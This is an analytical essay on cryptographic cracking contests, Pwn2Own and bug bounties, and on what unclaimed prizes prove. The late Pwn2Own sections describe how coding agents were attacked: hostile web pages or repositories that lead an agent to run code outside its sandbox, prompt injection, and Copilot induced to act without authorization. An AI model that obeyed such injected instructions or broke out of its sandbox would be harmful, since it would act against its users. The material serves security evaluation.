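In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that reading a single message had required 14,000 Pentium-level computers for four months, and that the FBI lacked such resources. McLellan (1997), in *Re: DES Challenge II*, observed that many people in industry similarly treated the 140 days and thousands of machines required as validation of DES.

DESCHALL had shown that the idle time of a large number of PCs was enough to find a DES key. The mistake was to treat that as the minimum effort required, when a better-equipped attacker might need far less. Blaze had warned about this too, arguing that such contests grossly overstate the difficulty of a search because the winners use general-purpose computers, which are bad at it.

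### The estimates and the machine

Much better estimates already existed. Wiener's *Efficient DES Key Search* (1993) presented a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. In 1996 seven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Rivest and Wiener, estimated that $50,000 worth of reprogrammable chips could find a key in four months. They recommended keys of at least 75 bits, or 90 for secrets that had to last 20 years. In late 1997 Wiener updated the 1993 design and cut the time to 35 minutes. Wiener calculated that 21 of the new chips would match the combined speed of all of DESCHALL's computers.

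But nobody had publicly built such a machine. Paul Kocher, who led the design of EFF's machine, wrote in RSA Laboratories' *CryptoBytes* (1999) that defenders of the export limits dismissed the paper estimates for ignoring component failures, heat and development costs. EFF set out to answer these objections by building one.

The basic part of EFF's machine was a "search unit," a small circuit that decrypts a block with one key, checks whether the result looks promising, and, if not, adds one to the key and tries again. Each unit tested 2.5 million keys a second, and each chip held 24 units. The machine that won in July 1998 had 1,728 chips, and an ordinary PC checked the promising keys. EFF budgeted $80,000 for design and assembly and $130,000 for materials, and volunteers wrote the software. Fewer than ten people worked on the machine, none full-time.

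The critics had been right to expect engineering trouble. The chips ran dangerously hot, the machine tripped the circuit breakers at EFF's headquarters, and a manufacturing flaw affected most of the search units. The team lowered the voltage and used software to test the units and work around those that failed.

EFF's machine was slower for its price than Wiener had predicted. His 1993 figures imply that $130,000 of hardware should find a key in about 27 hours on average, but EFF's needed about 108. Kocher explains that the team saved money by reusing an existing circuit design and choosing a cheap manufacturing process. Wiener's fourfold error was small compared with the error in the official picture, which had thousands of PCs running for months. In *The Current State of DES* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1998), Schneier called the old predictions "dead-on" and said the real news was how long the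 government had denied that such machines were possible.

The machine also made a secret attack look more plausible. In EFF's announcement, Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, pointed out that a vast internet project cannot be hidden, so nobody could use one against real secret messages. But a criminal group or a government could run a machine like EFF's without anyone noticing. EFF published the complete design so that others could check it or build their own.

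### Replacing DES

The government had begun looking for a successor to DES before anyone won a prize for breaking it. NIST officials started preparing in 1996 and announced the process for choosing an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) on January 2, 1997, the same day RSA announced its contest. The committee that writes security standards for American banks had also begun work on triple DES, which applies DES three times with different keys, because computers were getting faster.

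The contests seem to have made people more willing to give up DES in the meantime. In January 1999 NIST proposed triple DES as an interim replacement. In its notice, quoted in *NIST Credits Deep Crack* (Young, 1999), NIST said it could "no longer support the use of the DES for many applications" and cited EFF's machine. It added that the average search would take twice the winning 56 hours, since the machine had tried only a quarter of the keys. The bankers said new brute-force attacks were one reason they would speed up their own move. They still allowed ordinary DES for encoding PINs at cash machines, as long as every transaction used a new key.

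NIST had 15 candidates for AES by August 1998. It chose Rijndael in 2000 and published the standard, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, in November 2001. It did not withdraw DES until May 2005, almost eight years after the first break. Some products kept using DES after that. Wikipedia's *Deep Crack* describes an online service that two researchers launched in 2012 to attack MS-CHAPv2, a login protocol that still depended on DES. The service let the public recover a key in about a day.

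## Cipher contests that proved little: Telegram and SIKE

The RSA and DES challenges taught people most when somebody won. Other sponsors have hoped that nobody would win, so that they could present the unclaimed prize as proof of security, much as AI companies now do with theirs. Schneier (1998) attacked this use of prizes in "The Fallacy of Cracking Contests," an essay in *Crypto-Gram*. Most of his objections apply to two later contests, one for the messaging app Telegram and one for SIKE, a proposed encryption standard.

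### Schneier's argument

According to Schneier, cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret key. They also count many results as progress, including an attack that is too slow to use but shows that a cipher is weaker than advertised. Contest sponsors tend to disclose less and reward fewer results. Jaws Technologies, for example, published an encrypted file without explaining its algorithm and offered a prize only for the original text.

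In the mid-1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL ran a similar contest. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL in several ways, and Schneier reports that everyone came to regard it as badly flawed.

His next objection is that nobody knows how much work went into the failed attempts. If ten people spend 100 hours each, they may have done 1,000 hours of analysis, or they may all have tried the same things. Some may have had no relevant skill. DESCHALL's server could count the keys its volunteers had tried, but nobody can count the ideas people try against a cipher in the same way.

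The prizes are also too small to attract experts. At $125 an hour, which Schneier considered a conservative rate, $10,000 pays for two weeks of work and $100,000 pays for 20 weeks, assuming the expert is sure to win. An expert with a one-in-ten chance of winning $100,000 would earn $10,000 on average, which justifies only two weeks. Experts can usually do better by taking paid work or by studying a widely used system and publishing what they find.

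Finally, a prize might go unclaimed for many reasons. Schneier imagines offering $10,000 to anyone who breaks into his home and steals a book. If nobody does, perhaps no competent burglar heard about the offer, or one got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take. A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list made the same point about software: someone who finds a flaw during a contest may earn far more by waiting to exploit it until the product ships.

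Schneier's objections are all reasons to think that a flawed system usually has only a small probability, *d*, of losing its prize. If nobody can win against a sound system, an unclaimed prize should multiply the odds that the system is flawed by 1 − *d*. Someone who began by thinking a flaw 50% likely should lower that to 9% if *d* is 90%, but only to 49% if *d* is 5%.

One reply is that a sponsor can design a contest to make *d* larger, and Schneier partly agreed. He called the RSA factoring and DES contests fair and good because researchers already wanted to do the work and the prizes drew attention to it. His own team was offering $10,000 for the best outside criticism of Twofish, the cipher it had entered in the AES competition. The team had published the whole design, and entrants could win without breaking the cipher.

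The Twofish terms address the complaint about arbitrary rules, and they improve the incentives because partial progress can earn the money. But they lack the clear failure condition that made the RSA prizes easy to judge, since somebody has to decide which criticism is best. They also don't measure how much effort went into unsuccessful attacks, which would require reports of failed attempts like those CIRG requested from AI companies.

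### Telegram's contests

Telegram encrypts messages with MTProto, a protocol it designed itself. In December 2013, days after security expert Geoffroy Couprie published a critical review of the protocol, the company announced a contest. The Next Web's *Secure messaging app Telegram offers $200,000 to the first person who can* (2013) reported that Pavel Durov, Telegram's backer, would fund the $200,000 prize.

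In Telegram's contest, a user called Paul sent a user called Nick a message every day containing a secret email address, and the winner had to decrypt the address and write to it. According to Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, entrants had the app's source code, a description of the encryption and a live log of Paul's encrypted traffic. They could also send altered data to Telegram's server, but they could not impersonate it. If nobody had won by March 2014, Telegram was willing to provide tools for more complicated attacks.

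These limits ruled out some of the most worrying attackers. A government that seized Telegram's servers, or a dishonest employee, could do much more than read a log. The company nevertheless said in the FAQ that a contest that turned up no flaw would provide "indirect evidence" that the traffic was hard to decrypt. CoinDesk (2013) quoted a critic on the forum Hacker News who considered the contest a publicity stunt.

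Moxie Marlinspike, a developer of the rival app TextSecure, responded by describing a deliberately terrible protocol and inviting Telegram's developers to break it under conditions like those of their own contest. The protocol used a random number generator that many cryptographers suspected of containing an NSA backdoor, and an 896-bit RSA key that nobody signed or verified. An attacker who could interfere with the conversation could substitute another key. But an attacker with only a recording would have had to do something like factor an 896-bit number, which nobody did publicly until September 2026. A bad protocol could therefore have survived a contest like Telegram's.

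On December 21, 2013, Telegram's *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* announced that x7mz, a user of a Russian technology forum, had found a weakness in Secret Chats, the app's end-to-end encrypted conversations. Two people in a Secret Chat can compare pictures generated from their encryption key to check that nobody is intercepting the chat. The flaw would have let whoever controlled the server intercept it while the pictures still matched.

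This discovery could not win the $200,000 because entrants did not control the server, but Telegram paid x7mz $100,000 anyway. The company stressed that it had always controlled the server, so the threat had remained theoretical. Valsorda later described the flaw as an "unexplained backdoor-looking bug." Telegram also offered $500 to $100,000 or more for any report that led it to change its code or configuration. This offer was closer to a bug bounty and covered the kind of flaw that the contest had excluded.

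A new contest in November 2014 partly addressed the critics' objections. Telegram (2014) raised the prize to $300,000 and let entrants act as the server, which it said "vastly increases their capabilities." Entrants could now alter messages and try to place themselves between the two simulated users, Paul and Nick. However, Paul and Nick made every recommended security check and compared their key pictures through a separate channel, which many real users presumably don't do.

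Nobody won this contest either. When it ended in February 2015, Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* announced a command that revealed the encryption keys, a good practice that let anyone confirm the puzzle had a solution. The lack of a winner was stronger evidence of security than in the first contest because the attackers had more power.

It still covered only one kind of failure. An independent audit that spring found MTProto did not meet standard definitions of secure encryption. The finding was theoretical and gave nobody a way to read Paul's messages, so it would not have won either contest. Cryptographers later found four attacks on the protocol's successor and proved a slightly modified version secure under some new assumptions. Users learned far more about the protocol's strengths and weaknesses from this work than from two unclaimed prizes.

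Secret Chats are off by default and unavailable in groups, as Valsorda points out, so Telegram's servers handle most messages without end-to-end encryption. Even a perfect result in the second contest would have given no evidence about the security of those messages.

### SIKE's small challenges

The SIKE prizes avoided most of these mistakes. SIKE was meant to be a post-quantum way for two computers to agree on a secret key. Microsoft, some of whose researchers had helped design it, offered two prizes in June 2021, while NIST was considering SIKE as a standard.

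Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) offered $5,000 and $50,000 for solving two "toy" versions of SIKE. The strength of each version depended mainly on the size of a prime number, which had 182 bits in the smaller one, 217 in the larger, and 434 in the smallest version proposed for real use. Microsoft generated the problems during a live, recorded talk at a NIST conference. It published the code and a digital fingerprint of each answer so that anyone could check a solution. Winners had to explain their method and say how much computing it took.

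Craig Costello, a member of the SIKE team, explained the choice of sizes in *The Case for SIKE*. Costello, in *The Case for SIKE*, expected a mathematical breakthrough to put the small versions well within reach. Without one, solving them would take a large but feasible amount of computing. The best practical attack then known was a general-purpose search whose running time was about

(2.5 / *m*) × (*p*^(3/8) / √*w*) × *t*

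Here *p* is the prime, *m* is the number of processors, *w* is the amount of memory and *t* is the time for one basic step. Going from a 217-bit prime to a 434-bit one should multiply the work by roughly 3 × 10²⁴, assuming the same equipment and ignoring the change in *t*.

Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the smaller prize on August 28, 2021, after 80 days. They used a well-optimized version of a known search method, so their win provided a useful measurement of how much computing such an attack required, much as the RSA records did.

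The larger prize went unclaimed for another 11 months. On July 5, 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its selection process. Seventeen days later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven claimed the $50,000 prize with an entirely different attack, which also worked against the full-size versions. In *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, Doge Protocol (2022) shared Castryck and Decru's paper on NIST's public forum on July 30 and quoted the running times, all for a single processor core.

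| Version | Intended use | Time to break |
|---|---|---|
| 182 bits | $5,000 challenge | about 4 minutes |
| 217 bits | $50,000 challenge | about 6 minutes |
| 434 bits | NIST security level 1 | about 62 minutes |
| 503 bits | NIST security level 2 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 610 bits | NIST security level 3 | 8 hours 15 minutes |
| 751 bits | NIST security level 5 | 20 hours 37 minutes |

Level 1 is supposed to be at least as hard to break as a 128-bit cipher, and level 5 is the highest. By the old formula, the 434-bit version should have been trillions of trillions of times harder to break than the 217-bit challenge, but the new attack took about ten times as long to break the 434-bit version as the 217-bit one.

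David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, confirmed on the forum 14 minutes after the first post that the result was legitimate. He mentioned that hiding some information about the starting point of the calculation might repair SIKE, a fallback Costello had also described. Within two weeks another paper claimed to break the repaired version too. Microsoft Research's *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation (SIKE)* (2018) now carries a warning not to use SIKE because it is insecure.

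The challenge did detect the breakthrough, as Costello had intended. But while the larger prize was unclaimed, that was no reason to think a breakthrough was unlikely. It showed, at most, that nobody had been willing to spend the computing time the known methods required. The main uncertainty was whether a better method existed, and a reader who used the formula to extrapolate from the small versions to the large ones would have assumed that none did.

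Expert review did no better than the prize at exposing SIKE's weakness, although Schneier had argued that the true measure of trustworthiness is the amount of analysis, and SIKE had received quite a lot. Costello, who admitted to "a strong partisan bias," pointed out that the best attack on the underlying problem had not improved in ten years, whereas attacks on factoring and several other famous problems had improved in their first decade. Some researchers had long been uneasy about extra information that SIKE's users exchanged, and others had tried to exploit it but failed against the proposed versions. Costello considered that information a success of the design, but the new attack relied on it. Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour* quoted Jao as calling the approach "really unexpected."

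A sponsor can at least pay for ideas as well as computing. TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, has offered prizes for attacks on another post-quantum system, McEliece. Some go to whoever solves the hardest problem in a graded series, and judges award another for the best theoretical work. The graded problems measure what known methods can do, and the theoretical prize gives people a reason to report an advance before it breaks anything. But both sets of results would still look reassuring if there were an attack nobody had discovered.

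### HAWK

Four years after SIKE was broken, another candidate standard, the digital signature scheme HAWK, lost much of its claimed strength. Its designers submitted it to NIST in June 2023, and in May 2026 NIST chose it as one of nine schemes for the third round of a competition for additional signatures.

*HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025) proposes two versions for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, and a smaller one, HAWK-256, as a "challenge parameter set" for cryptographers to attack. So HAWK had a public target like SIKE's, although the introduction to the specification does not mention a prize.

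On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that human experts had not found in two years of review. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found it. One Anthropic researcher worked with the model, mostly helping to manage the project, and knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant mathematics. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

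Anthropic described the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, meaning that the designers would have to double the key size to restore the original security. The estimated work to break HAWK-256 fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack was expected to take three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Those two versions still require far too many operations to break in practice, so this was a much less complete break than SIKE's.

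It was enough to end HAWK's candidacy. Anthropic had told the designers in June, and they withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement. According to the HAWK website, simple repairs such as doubling the parameters would have made the scheme uncompetitive with others.

The human reviewers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but they had not found one that worked against HAWK. Van Gent told Leiden University (2026) that, in hindsight, only one modest step had been missing. An outsider who knew only that HAWK had reached the third round could not have known how close the reviewers had come to an attack.

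The effort needed to look for such steps is also changing. Researchers from Anthropic and several universities published a set of 191 codebreaking tasks in July 2026, and The Hacker News reports that each of the five models they tested broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes. If a few days of computing can replace months of an expert's time, a scheme's record against human attackers may be a poor guide to how it will fare against the next model.

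HAWK-256 was most useful for checking the attack after it had been found. Anthropic's code recovers a working HAWK-256 key, signs a message and checks the signature with the designers' own software, so a skeptic can test the claim without following the mathematics. The model also found a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, but that attack still takes far too much computation to run, so the company could not test it the same way. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

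## The Pwn2Own hacking contest

Anthropic could prove the attack on HAWK with code that forged a signature. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can be nearly as convincing by taking control of a computer in front of judges, and the Pwn2Own contest has paid people to do that since 2007. Its name comes from the hacker slang "pwn", meaning to take control of a device, and from the first contest's prize, which included the laptop itself. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a program run by the security company Trend Micro that buys newly found flaws, now holds the contest several times a year. Two of its 2026 events, in Berlin in May and in Cork in October, paid a total of $2.56 million for 145 zero-days, flaws that the vendor does not yet know about or has not fixed.

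### How the contest works

Zero Day Initiative's published rules for Berlin listed every target and its prize, from $20,000 for targets such as Chroma, a database for AI applications, to $250,000 for Microsoft's Hyper-V Client, which runs one operating system inside another. The targets run on the latest, fully patched operating systems, normally with default settings. Contestants register in advance and attack in person, and a random draw decides who goes first.

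Each contestant gets three ten-minute attempts, all within half an hour. To win, they must make the target run instructions of their choosing and get past its defenses, including any sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a hijacked program can do. Contestants cannot intervene once an attack has started.

Contestants usually prove that a hack worked by making the target do something harmless and easy to see. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026), ZDI's running account of the event, describes one winner who made the target open many calculator programs. In Cork, a team took over an office printer and played the game *Doom* on its screen, according to *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026).

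Winners immediately hand ZDI a working copy of the attack and a paper explaining every flaw it uses. ZDI passes these to the vendor, which has 90 days to release a fix before ZDI publishes the details (Infosecurity Magazine, *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*, 2026).

The flaw also has to be new. If the vendor or ZDI already knows about it, ZDI calls the entry a "collision" and can pay less or nothing, because the prize is for information that lets a vendor fix something, and a second report of the same flaw adds little. Paying less also discourages people from entering with flaws they picked up from someone else. But the payment reflects what the vendor learned rather than the danger to customers, who may be in as much danger from a known flaw as from a new one until the fix arrives.

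ZDI decides what counts as a successful entry and how much to deduct for a collision, and it can change the rules without notice. This is a weaker precommitment than that of RSA Laboratories, which defined failure as someone producing a pair of prime factors. In practice, though, there is little to dispute because entries must include running code.

Trend Micro also has a commercial reason to want winners, much as RSA Data Security did in the DES contests. It sells security software and, according to Gibson, claims that flaws disclosed through ZDI let it protect customers an average of 115 days before the rest of the industry. Such a sponsor has little reason to make the contest artificially hard.

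Contestants find the flaws and write the attacks beforehand, often over weeks, so the time an attack takes on stage is almost no indication of the effort behind it. The ten-minute limit mainly tests whether the attack is reliable. The contest is a better measure of price. A $40,000 win shows that at least one capable person was willing to hand over a working attack for that much. Schneier's doubts about unclaimed prizes also apply when nobody wins.

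### From a free laptop to $1 million

The first contest took place in 2007 at CanSecWest, a security conference in Vancouver. The conference's organizer, Dragos Ruiu, offered Apple laptops to anyone who could break into them. The original rules required an attack that worked over the network without any action by the laptop's user, and nobody managed it on the first day. The organizers then allowed attacks that began with the user visiting a web page, and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) added a $10,000 prize. Dino Dai Zovi found a flaw and wrote an attack overnight, and Shane Macaulay used it at the conference to win. The laptops had the same flaw on the first day, but the original rules excluded this attack.

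Browsers soon became the main targets, and Google's Chrome gained a reputation for surviving. In 2009 contestants broke Safari, Internet Explorer and Firefox but not Chrome. In 2010 nobody tried to break Chrome. In 2011 Google offered $20,000 of its own money, but one registered contestant didn't appear and another team focused on a BlackBerry phone. News stories nevertheless reported that Chrome had survived for a third year in a row.

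Charlie Miller, who broke Safari at the 2009 contest, said afterward that he also had a Chrome flaw but did not know how to exploit it because of the browser's sandbox. His statement was modest evidence that the sandbox made attacks harder, and also evidence that Chrome had an unfixed flaw, which the contest result alone would not have revealed.

Nobody attacked Chrome at the contest in the other two years. The chance that someone would win the prize for breaking a flawed browser (*d* in the previous section's formula) was close to zero, so the lack of a winner should have barely changed people's opinions. The lack of entrants does suggest that Chrome was harder to break than its rivals, since a contestant who can win similar money for any of several browsers will probably choose the easiest. But even the hardest of four browsers to break can be well within the reach of an attacker who specifically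 wants to break it.

In 2012, contestants wanted to attack Chrome. Google had withdrawn its sponsorship shortly before the contest because winners had to reveal only the flaw that got them into the browser and could keep the sandbox escape secret. ZDI argued that escapes were worth so much that requiring their disclosure would drive contestants away. Google set up a rival contest, Pwnium, at the same conference. It offered $60,000 for a complete attack using only Chrome's own flaws, up to a total of $1 million, and required winners to disclose everything.

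Hackers broke Chrome on the first day of both contests. At Pwn2Own, a team from VUPEN, a French company that sold attacks to governments, broke it within minutes after preparing for about six weeks. VUPEN kept the sandbox escape for its customers. At Pwnium, Sergey Glazunov won $60,000, and a researcher using the name Pinkie Pie won another $60,000 two days later. Chrome's three years of reported survival had given little indication that it would be broken.

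Both sides of the disclosure dispute had a point. VUPEN's behavior confirmed that some contestants would not sell an escape at the contest's prices. But Google could not fix a flaw nobody had described to it, so a win without full disclosure proved that Chrome was vulnerable but left its users exposed. Google returned as a sponsor in 2013, when the rules required complete attacks and the Chrome prize was $100,000. The 2026 rules still require winners to explain every flaw in the chain.

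In 2025, ZDI and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, made the largest single offer: $1 million for a "zero-click" attack that would take over a phone through WhatsApp without the user doing anything. A researcher registered but withdrew before the demonstration and gave ZDI the findings privately. WhatsApp said the findings were two low-risk flaws that could not be used to run code.

The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) was more positive about the attempt. In *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, Childs (2026) wrote that the contest "came close to seeing a functioning exploit" and added, "We know the bugs are out there." Outsiders cannot tell how close the researcher came, because a withdrawn entry leaves no public evidence. Still, ZDI did not treat the unclaimed $1 million prize as a sign that WhatsApp was secure. For 2026, it cut the zero-click prize to $300,000.

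### Berlin 2026

The Berlin contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days over three days. The largest awards were for attacks on widely used business software, including $200,000 for taking over Microsoft Exchange, an email server. The winning team, DEVCORE, earned $505,000.

The event was also the first Pwn2Own to include coding agents, which are programs that let an AI model read files, write code and run commands on a user's computer. The Berlin contest offered $40,000 each for hacking OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and $30,000 for Cursor, a rival product. The table combines the results from all three days. One of the four entries against Anthropic's tools targeted Claude Desktop, a related program.

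| Target | Attempts | Won with a new flaw | Worked, but the flaw was known | Failed | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Claude Code and Claude Desktop | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | $70,000 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |

Ten of the 11 attacks worked. Every attack in the Claude row succeeded on stage, although nobody won with a new flaw. On the first day, Childs recorded an entry against Claude Code that used a flaw Anthropic already knew about but evidently had not fixed in the version on stage.

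Collisions can help estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search independently and find ten flaws each, five of them the same. Each team has found half of the other's flaws, which suggests that such teams could find roughly 20 in total. If they had no flaws in common, the total would probably be much larger. Windows 11 looked more like the second case, since five entrants in Berlin each gained elevated privileges on it with flaws that ZDI accepted as new.

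This does not show that Claude Code had few flaws left, because teams that use similar tools tend to find the same ones, and the contest does not report everything a team finds. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) mentions that teams attacking one NVIDIA product said they had found many ways in, though they needed only one to win. The count of 47 zero-days is therefore the minimum number that the contestants knew of.

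ZDI's results list 49 entries. Contestants withdrew five and attempted 44, and eight of those attempts failed because the contestant could not get the attack working in the time allowed. In five of the eight cases, somebody else broke the same target at the same event: Codex, Microsoft SharePoint, Red Hat Linux, NVIDIA's Container Toolkit and VMware ESXi. Childs reported the SharePoint failure on the second day, and another team won $100,000 for breaking SharePoint on the third. Only one contestant attacked a sixth target, an Oracle database, in Berlin. That attempt failed, but another team broke the database in Cork five months later.

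Safari and Firefox each faced one failed attempt in Berlin, and contestants withdrew one other entry against Safari and two against Firefox. Both browsers survived the contest, but that result rests on two attempts that ran out of time. The results list no attempt on Chrome, and nobody attacked three of the 13 AI-related targets.

Some targets may go unbroken for reasons that have little to do with their security. Trend Micro notes that Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own computer, changes so often that a contestant can spend weeks on an attack only to find it doesn't work on the latest version. Frequent updates give users some protection, but they can also deter contestants without making the target much harder for criminals, who can attack anyone still running an old version.

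ZDI also had to turn people away. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Closes With $1.3 Million in Zero-Day Payouts* (2026) reported that the contest had run out of slots for the first time in its 19 years. A person without a slot may well have had a working attack, but it would not appear as a win, a failure or a withdrawal. The published results therefore cover only the attackers ZDI had room for.

AI probably contributed to the crowding, since it speeds up the search for flaws, though Trend Micro does not offer this as the explanation. Trend Micro asked contestants in some of the private disclosures how they had used AI, and all had used a language model in some way. Nearly all had used one to write the required paper, and many had used a coding agent to look for flaws. Everyone reported that the agents raised a lot of false alarms. Some teams used AI mainly to develop the attack after finding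 a flaw.

None of the contestants the author spoke to reported using Anthropic's Mythos, the model that later found the attack on HAWK, so the Berlin results reflect what people could do with more widely available tools.

### Cork, October 2026

ZDI responded to the crowding by restricting entry to its next contest, in Cork. Contestants needed at least $15,000 in past earnings from ZDI, although ZDI could admit up to ten entries from people who had earned less. It also capped entries at 80 overall and five per contestant. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026) gives the final number of entries as "more than 60," so the overall cap does not seem to have kept anyone out. The earnings requirement might have kept out talented newcomers, whom an open challenge is supposed to attract.

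The Cork contest paid $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days, up from $1,024,750 for 73 at the 2025 contest in Ireland (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*). The increase does not necessarily mean that products had become less secure, because ZDI had changed the targets, prices and entry rules.

ZDI offered $300,000 for a remote attack on Google's Pixel 10 or Apple's iPhone 17, and $50,000 for one on Samsung's Galaxy S26. Antipov (2026) reports in *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн* that contestants broke the Samsung phone six times in the first two days. Three teams broke the Pixel on the last day and earned $562,500 between them, including the full $300,000 for Ikotas Labs. No team registered for a remote attack on the iPhone.

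The iPhone result matches the Chrome result of 2010. It might mean that the iPhone is harder to break than the Pixel, or that people who can break it have better offers from brokers, who also buy such attacks. If the Pixel contest had ended a day earlier, Google could also have pointed to an unclaimed $300,000 prize.

### Breaking a coding agent and jailbreaking a model

Codex was hacked again in Cork, where Ikotas Labs exploited a single flaw. The contest did not test OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against dangerous answers, so the repeated hacks of their AI tools do not show that those safeguards failed.

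An attack on a coding agent had to begin with something the attacker controlled, such as a web page or code repository, that the agent would read during ordinary work. It then had to run code outside the agent's sandbox and beyond its permissions. Such an attack is a conventional software exploit. Trend Micro traced the weaknesses largely to older developer tools that the agents rely on, and to agents asking users to approve risks the users could not judge.

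ZDI's Berlin rules put model jailbreaks out of scope unless they crossed a security boundary of this kind. For Cork, ZDI also excluded prompts that coerce a model into malicious actions. It said that prompts in a valid entry should be "model-agnostic," meaning the attack should not depend on which AI model the agent uses. Such a flaw would therefore remain even if the model were replaced with one that never gave a dangerous answer, and fixing it would not stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon.

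OpenAI's April 2026 biology bounty also concerned Codex, but it tested a different claim from the Berlin contest, and success in one would not be evidence about the claim tested in the other. Someone who got GPT-5.5 to answer all five biology questions in Codex would have met the condition for OpenAI's reward but won nothing in Berlin. The Berlin contestants could win $40,000 by taking over a computer through Codex, which did not require asking the model about biology.

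The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily people can check them. Judges can confirm an exploit by seeing a calculator open on a machine that should have blocked it, without grading how dangerous the result is. One prize in Berlin came closer to the boundary between the two kinds. ZDI offered a $50,000 bonus for making Microsoft's Copilot assistant take at least two unauthorized actions, such as sending emails as the victim. But the contestant still had to take over an Office program by ordinary means first, and the judges only had to see whether the actions took place.

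Some attacks fall between the two categories. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Success can depend on the model's judgment as well as the program's permissions, and the same text may work on one run and fail on the next. The Cork exclusions appear to rule out many such attacks. This keeps the results easy to judge, but it leaves one of the more worrying risks of coding agents largely outside the contest.

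## Vendor bug-bounty programs

Vendors' own bug bounties stay open all year and cover far more of their products than Pwn2Own, a three-day contest with a short list of targets. TechRadar's *Google will now pay up to $1.5 million* reports that Google paid a record $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025, about 13 times what Pwn2Own Berlin paid the following May.

Vendors spend most of their bounty money on reports of individual flaws, but some goes to people who defeat a particular defense. Those rewards are the closest precedent for the prizes that AI companies offer for getting past their safeguards.

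### From report to payment

On April 22, 2025, a researcher known as Micky told Google about a flaw that let an attacker escape Chrome's sandbox. Google fixed it in mid-May and published the details that summer. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* then reported the payment, the highest the program offered.

Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as revised in November 2024, cover nearly any security flaw in a released or preview version of the browser. They exclude flaws in code less than 48 hours old, and Google rarely pays for flaws in code up to a week old because its own automated tests have probably found them already. Researchers may attack only their own computers.

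Google's engineers have to reproduce a reported flaw. Google asks for the smallest test case that triggers it and a clear list of steps, and a report that contains only a crash log may earn nothing. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study based on Google's internal records, notes that most reports do not lead the company to identify a flaw in a product.

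If two people report the same flaw, the first actionable report normally earns the reward. Google added the word "actionable" to this rule partly to stop people from filing nearly empty reports just to be first. When a later report is more helpful to the engineers, the two researchers may split the reward.

Many vendors rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, a flaw whose damage stays within the component under attack gets a score of

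6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + 8.22 × *V* × *L* × *P* × *U*

rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10. *C*, *I* and *A* measure the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and each is 0.56 for a total loss. The other four numbers measure how easy the attack is. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a machine has *V* = 0.85 (it works over a network), *L* = 0.77 (it needs no special conditions), *P* = 0.85 (it needs no account) and *U* = 0.85 (the user does nothing), for a score of 9.8. If the user has to click on something, *U* falls to 0.62 and the score to 8.8.

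Google and Apple base their rewards mainly on the target and on what the researcher demonstrates. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) does not measure how hard a flaw was to find, and it was not designed to grade jailbreaks, which need their own scale.

After a flaw is fixed, a panel at Google decides on the payment at its "sole discretion." The Chrome team normally makes the report public 14 weeks after the fix, so outsiders can see what the company paid for. Apple resolves most reports within 90 days and pays nothing to anyone who publishes a flaw before the fix is available.

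Researchers also take a legal risk, since probing someone else's system can violate anti-hacking laws. Many programs therefore offer "safe harbor," a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A vendor's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems a test touches, so a clear scope protects the researcher as well as the vendor.

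### What Apple, Google and Microsoft pay

The table lists selected rewards as of late 2026. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and Titan M is a security chip in Google's Pixel phones. The figures come from Apple, SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* and Gangwar's *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (2026).

| Company | What the researcher has to demonstrate | Reward |
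|---|---|---|
| Apple | Control of the kernel over a network, with no action by the user | up to $2,000,000 |
| Apple | Control of the kernel from a web page in Safari | up to $1,000,000 |
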